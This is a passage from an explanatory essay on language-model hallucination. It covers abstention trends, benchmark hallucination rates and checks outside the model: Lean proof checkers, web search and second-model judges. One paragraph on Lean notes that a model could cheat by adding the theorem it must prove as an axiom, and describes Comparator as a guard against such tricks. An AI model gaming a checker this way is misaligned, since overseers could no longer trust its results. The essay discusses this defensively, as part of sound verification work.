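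The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and the model that graded the responses agreed with human graders only 88% of the time. But another comparison in the study, using copies of Tülu 3 that its developers released after each stage of post-training, showed an effect in the same direction. Post-training as a whole improved abstention on most kinds of question, but its last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, reduced abstention.

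OpenAI's models showed a similar trend on SimpleQA. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* gives hallucination rates of 44% for the reasoning model o1, 51% for its successor o3 and 79% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why.

For unanswerable questions, at least, models seem to have more trouble acting on doubt than detecting it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. That fits the training view, because the usual reward gives nothing for abstaining. It is weaker evidence about facts the model never learned. The model can check the text of a question for a missing dog's weight, but a birthday it never learned is missing from its memory instead.

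Later reasoning models show that the trend was reversible. In the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues discuss, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini. OpenAI also measured errors on real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these figures:

| | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
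|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The last column counts what the user still receives. By these figures, o3 made roughly 1.1 incorrect claims per response and gpt-5-thinking about 0.3, a drop of about 70%, while correct claims fell by only 6%. Browsing makes the improvement hard to interpret, because gpt-5-thinking may have been better at searching rather than at knowing when to hold back.

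OpenAI has since advertised further progress, describing GPT-6.1 Terra as "a significant step up on factuality" in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* (October 2026). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation of performance on cases flagged by users. Such tests can exaggerate progress. If users flagged the cases because an older model got them wrong, that model will score badly on them, and almost any new model will look better.

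### What a 4% hallucination rate means

The best current evidence on stored facts comes from AA-Omniscience. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, in its own words and without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

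Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4%, the lowest on the board, is a share of the questions it failed to get right, not of all its answers. To find wrong answers as a share of all questions:

wrong share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

The 4% figure is also for Carbon at medium reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a rate of 11% and an accuracy of 58% at high effort, so Carbon answered about 5% of all the questions wrongly (0.11 × 0.42). The table gives the same breakdown for other leading models, with some figures calculated from their net scores.

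| Model (reasoning effort) | Right | Wrong | Partly right or withheld | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also has a 50% rate on this version. On the previous version, which had more easy questions, it got 63% right and about 19% wrong.

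Fable has by far the highest hallucination rate in the table and also the best net score. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable is well ahead if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but Carbon overtakes it once a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right one does good. At that ratio, a model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure.

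### Better discrimination or more abstention?

Google's low rates could mean that its models have become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, or that they decline more questions of every kind. Three of these models took the previous version of the test. The first row uses figures from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the last uses Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The middle row combines that article's accuracy figure with a net score of 33, derived from a comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026).

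| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or withheld | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% |

Abstention clearly rose, and it rose selectively. Between the first row and the last, wrong answers fell by about four-fifths and right answers by only 7%, whereas indiscriminate abstention would have reduced both by the same proportion.

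The three models probably don't know the same facts. If they did, their scores would indicate a filter far better than the discrimination gap seems to allow. Argon is newer and may know much that Gemini 3 Pro didn't, so it could be withholding many right answers that the older model could never have given. We can't tell from the scores, because "I don't know" earns the same whether or not the model had the right answer.

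The missing figure is the number of questions a model would get right if it had to answer them all. The next table shows three possibilities for Carbon at high effort, counting its partly right answers as withheld. The last column is the AUROC of a confidence score that would produce these results if the scores of right and wrong answers each followed a bell curve of the same width.

| Accuracy if Carbon answered everything | Share of right answers withheld | Share of wrong answers blocked | Implied AUROC |
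|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 6% | 88% | 0.97 |
| 75% | 23% | 82% | 0.88 |
| 85% | 32% | 69% | 0.76 |

The middle row has the same starting point and final error rate as the simulation by Yona and colleagues. Carbon would discard 23% of the right answers, compared with 52% for the filter in that simulation.

Carbon's implied AUROC falls within the published range of 0.70 to 0.85 only if it could get at least 78% of the questions right. That would put its knowledge close to that of Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the leaderboard. Carbon's knowledge is probably more limited, so its discrimination is probably better than the older results would predict. This counts against the conjecture that models have improved almost entirely by storing more facts, but it doesn't show that the gap has closed. At an AUROC of 0.95, a filter would withhold few right answers. Carbon would reach that level only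 if it could get no more than about 65% of the questions right, which is possible but unproven.

The comparison is imperfect because the published range comes from other tests, and AUROC depends on the questions as well as the model. A test that mixes very easy and very obscure questions makes it easier to know when to abstain. Memorised test questions are a smaller worry. When Artificial Analysis compared the public and private questions across 86 models, the average scores differed by only 0.2 points.

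Artificial Analysis could resolve most of this by rerunning the test with an instruction to answer every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. The share of previously withheld answers that were right would show which row of the table is closest. Asking for a confidence figure with each answer would be even better, because researchers could then compare Carbon and Fable at the same level of abstention.

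### Whether training made the difference

How readily a model abstains can evidently change a lot without a new architecture. The same model, Carbon, has a hallucination rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. The rate also fell from 88% to about 49% between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, while accuracy barely moved. Anthropic's models went the other way in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. It also gave slightly more right answers, so the net score stayed the same. These changes between versions look more like the result of post-training than of a redesign, although the scores can't prove it.

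Developers now have some incentive to reduce the hallucination rate, because Artificial Analysis includes it in its overall index of model intelligence. Accuracy on this test has a weight of 10% in the index, and a low hallucination rate has a separate weight of 5%. A model that always abstained would get the full 5%, so the index rewards caution even if the model isn't selective about which questions it declines.

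The companies' announcements contain little about the cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but this refers to the model as a whole, and Astra is not among the models with low hallucination rates. The two Artificial Analysis articles on Google's models report the low rates without explaining them. Post-training could account for the extra caution. If Carbon's discrimination has improved too, that could be due to its training, its size or an undisclosed design change, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these causes.

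## What do checks outside the model add?

AA-Omniscience requires models to answer from memory, but people rarely have to. When they are unsure, they can look up a date, check a sum with a calculator or ask a colleague. A fair comparison with people therefore has to include the tools around the model. These tools differ in how much they can guarantee. A proof checker can establish that an argument is valid, while a search can at best show that a source supports a claim, and a second model acting as judge gives another fallible opinion.

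### Proof checkers

Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, gives every mathematical statement an exact form and treats a proof as code. Its core is the kernel, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. A model's proof goes through these steps:

1. The model writes the statement and the proof in Lean, mostly using short commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an equation.
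2. Lean expands the tactics into a full proof that spells out every step.
3. The kernel compares each step with fixed rules. If the proof has already established that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4, the kernel accepts "12 is even" as the next step. It would reject "13 is even".
4. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof and reports an error, and the model can try again.

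The kernel's verdict doesn't depend on how plausible a step sounds or how confident the model is. It accepts 14 × 14 = 196 because both sides equal the same number, and it rejects 14 × 14 = 197 even if the model would rate it as correct. Probes on hidden states tend to miss errors that the model would rate as correct.

This exactness matters most when the model is usually wrong. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a proof independently has a 1% chance of being right. After 500 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, and an exact checker will find it. A checker that also passed 5% of the wrong proofs would accept, on average, about 25 wrong proofs and five right ones.

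An outside checker can let people rely on a proof they cannot yet follow. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) explains the conjecture roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation would do. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years and found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with irrelevant citations and claims scattered throughout. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. But it came with a Lean certificate, so mathematicians could already rely on the result.

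The model behind OpenAI's math collection was far from reliable. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave it about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, of which 42% had complete Lean certificates. OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the others "could have issues". It retracted three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

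In an earlier test, experts had to do all the checking. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). After expert feedback, OpenAI thought at least five were probably correct, but experts had found an error in one that the company had been confident about, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Several others were still under review.

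Lean's guarantee also has limits. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) explains that a passing proof establishes the formal statement relative to its axioms and assumptions. The kernel doesn't check whether that statement means what people intended. If someone accidentally writes a theorem about numbers that are both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of anything about them, because there are no such numbers. So a person still has to read the statement, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof. Leech and colleagues give the example of a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which has a 199-page paper and a nine-line formal statement.

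A model could also cheat, for instance by adding the result it is supposed to prove as an axiom. According to the Lean manual, some code can add theorems that the kernel has never checked. A tool called Comparator guards against such tricks by comparing a statement written by a person in one file with the model's proof in another. According to the documentation on ecosyste.ms, a proof passes only if it proves the person's statement, uses only the permitted axioms and satisfies the kernel.

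Formal checking used to be too slow for everyday use. Lee describes a project to verify a proof in Lean, which the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 and a large team finished in July 2022. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) is a mathematician's report of putting a 145-page paper into Lean with collaborators in about 36 hours. The proofs differ, so the times aren't strictly comparable, but time is no longer the main obstacle. The main obstacle now is that most of what people ask language models has no formal statement, so a checker can't derive an answer such as Kalai's birthday from axioms.

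### Search

A model can check published facts by searching the web, which works very well on short questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5-thinking with web search reaches 95.1% on SimpleQA. About 3% of that test's questions are thought to be faulty, so there is little room to improve.

Fan and colleagues built a harder test, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model adds two follow-up questions to each, and the model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims. A judging program then opens the sources and checks a sample of claims. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference is wrong or the source doesn't support it. For programming questions, the judging program instead counts responses that use nonexistent packages or functions.

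The researchers tested two models from late 2025 both with and without web search. Lower is better.

| Hallucination rate, without → with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
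| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2. Two of the rates rose, but the increases were small enough that they could be due to chance. The improvement is larger than most from redesigned networks, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

Much of what remains comes from misread sources. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted wrong references and unsupported content separately, and a claim could have both faults:

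| Share of claims, without → with search | Wrong reference | Content the source doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

With search, the models seldom cited a wrong paper, but they often misstated the contents of the papers they cited. One model, for example, cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Part of the problem was that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found. Opus cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which probably explains some of the difference between them.

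These rates overstate how often the models got facts wrong. A true claim counts as a hallucination if its citation doesn't support it, and the instruction to cite sources encourages detailed claims that are easy to get wrong. But a reader who trusts a citation without opening it would miss these errors.

A search can also fail before the model reads anything. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, which reports tests with BBC news stories in six languages, points out that a question may contain a false premise or the search may return a page without the needed fact. Even a page with an answer may be incorrect, as when hundreds of sites copy the same wrong birthday.

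Errors that get past the check can spread. In HalluHard, 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates also rose in later turns on tasks that required citations. This is some evidence for LeCun's concern that models build on their own mistakes, although the rate fell on programming tasks as the questions became narrower.

A system could compare each reasoning step with the source text before the user sees it. *Eidoku* (Miya, 2025) describes a small prototype that turns the text into a network of people and things, then rejects a step if nothing in the text connects it to the rest. It doesn't use the model's own probability for the step. On a purpose-built set of examples, the prototype rejected fluent statements that had no such connection. But it tests whether the text supports a statement, not whether the statement is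 true, so it could also reject Kalai's real birthday if the text didn't mention it.

### A second model as judge

Developers often ask a second model to check the first. This works for any kind of text, but the judge can make mistakes too. To find out how often, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims about research papers, which took about ten hours, and compared three automatic judges with the students' agreed verdicts:

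| Agreement on whether | The reference is right | The source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE, which reads only search snippets | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge, which opens full documents | 97.0% | 87.9% |

The judges were as good as people at spotting wrong references but somewhat worse at spotting misread sources, the more common fault. HalluHard's judge disagreed with the students on about one claim in eight, so some of the hallucinations it counted may be its own errors. The sample is too small to rank the judges reliably.

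HalluHard's judge is GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning. Without extended reasoning or web search, GPT-5-mini hallucinated at an average rate of 75.9% on the benchmark. It therefore probably succeeds as a judge more because of the documents it reads than because of what it learned in training.

A judge without documents has to rely on its own memory, which may contain the same errors as the model it checks. Suppose a model gets 20 answers out of 100 wrong, and the judge misses 30% of errors of any kind. The judge then passes six wrong answers. If it has learned the same falsehood as the model in half of the 20 cases, it passes those ten and about three of the others, or 13 in total. Two models trained on similar web pages could easily share a widely copied mistake.

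Agreement with people doesn't measure how often this happens, and neither does the main result for judges in *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026). The best judges identified known hallucinations about the author's life with an F1 score of 0.93, using his own biography as the answer key. F1 is high only when a judge catches most errors and raises few false alarms, but an average over all errors can hide the shared ones.

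A direct test would give a model acting as judge wrong answers to the same questions, some written by the same model and some by other companies' models. If the judge accepted more of its own model's errors than equally plausible errors from the others, the reason would probably be that the judge and the model that wrote the answers make the same mistakes. Researchers could then repeat the test with search to see how many of those errors a source would expose.

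### When to search and what to trust

Yona and colleagues argue that a model still needs an internal signal of doubt even if it can look up every fact. In their terms, tools solve a storage problem, because the model no longer has to remember everything, but they create a control problem, because something has to decide when to use them and how far to trust the results.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model answering from memory has a 98% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 40. A search gives the right answer 95% of the time.

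| Policy | Expected right answers | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 67 | 0 |
| Always search | 95 | 100 |
| Search only for the 40 doubtful questions | 97 | 40 |

Selective search uses fewer searches than searching for every question, and it is slightly more accurate because it doesn't replace a reliable memory with a less reliable search result. But the model has to tell which questions it can answer reliably from memory, and good calibration alone doesn't ensure that it can.

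When a source contradicts the model, the model also needs its own confidence to choose between the two answers, and that confidence must be calibrated as well as discriminate between right and wrong answers. Suppose the model remembers one date, a web page gives another, and pages of this kind are right 80% of the time. If the model's memory has a 90% chance of being right and the two sources make independent errors, the remembered date is more likely to be correct, at 64% to 29%. If its memory has only a 30% chance, the page's date is more likely, at 74% to 8%. In each case, the remaining probability is that both are wrong. An overconfident model would reject good sources, and one that trusted every page would give up correct answers.

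Yona and colleagues cite four studies to say that current search agents systematically overuse their tools, but they give no figures for how much. Researchers could measure this by asking an agent each question several times without tools, then counting how many of its searches are for questions it answered correctly every time. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the problem because they score only the final answer. A model can do well on them because its search engine is good, then fail when the search returns nothing useful.

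The internal signal may also be weakest where search would help most. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. They suspect that obscure items appear in the training text just often enough to encourage a guess. The name circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku failed in a similar way when Karpathy's familiar name led the model to credit him with a paper that other people wrote. A rule that triggers a search only when the internal signal indicates uncertainty would miss such cases. For citations, doses and other details where errors could do serious harm, a developer may do better to require a search every time.

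### Outputs that nothing outside can check

For some questions, the model has nothing to consult. A search can't find a stranger's birthday if nobody has published it, and a second model has no better information. New facts about obscure subjects may not be on the web yet. Nobody can check a forecast until the event, and advice on whether to change jobs has no reference answer to check it against. Outside checks also can't directly confirm a model's statement that it is guessing, though a program can compare that statement with the answers the model gives when asked the same question several times.

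People have to rely on their own sense of doubt in the same situations. The birthday question is the easiest case, because "I don't know" is a complete and correct reply. Someone who asks for a forecast or advice still needs an answer, and a model can at most add an honest indication of how sure it is.
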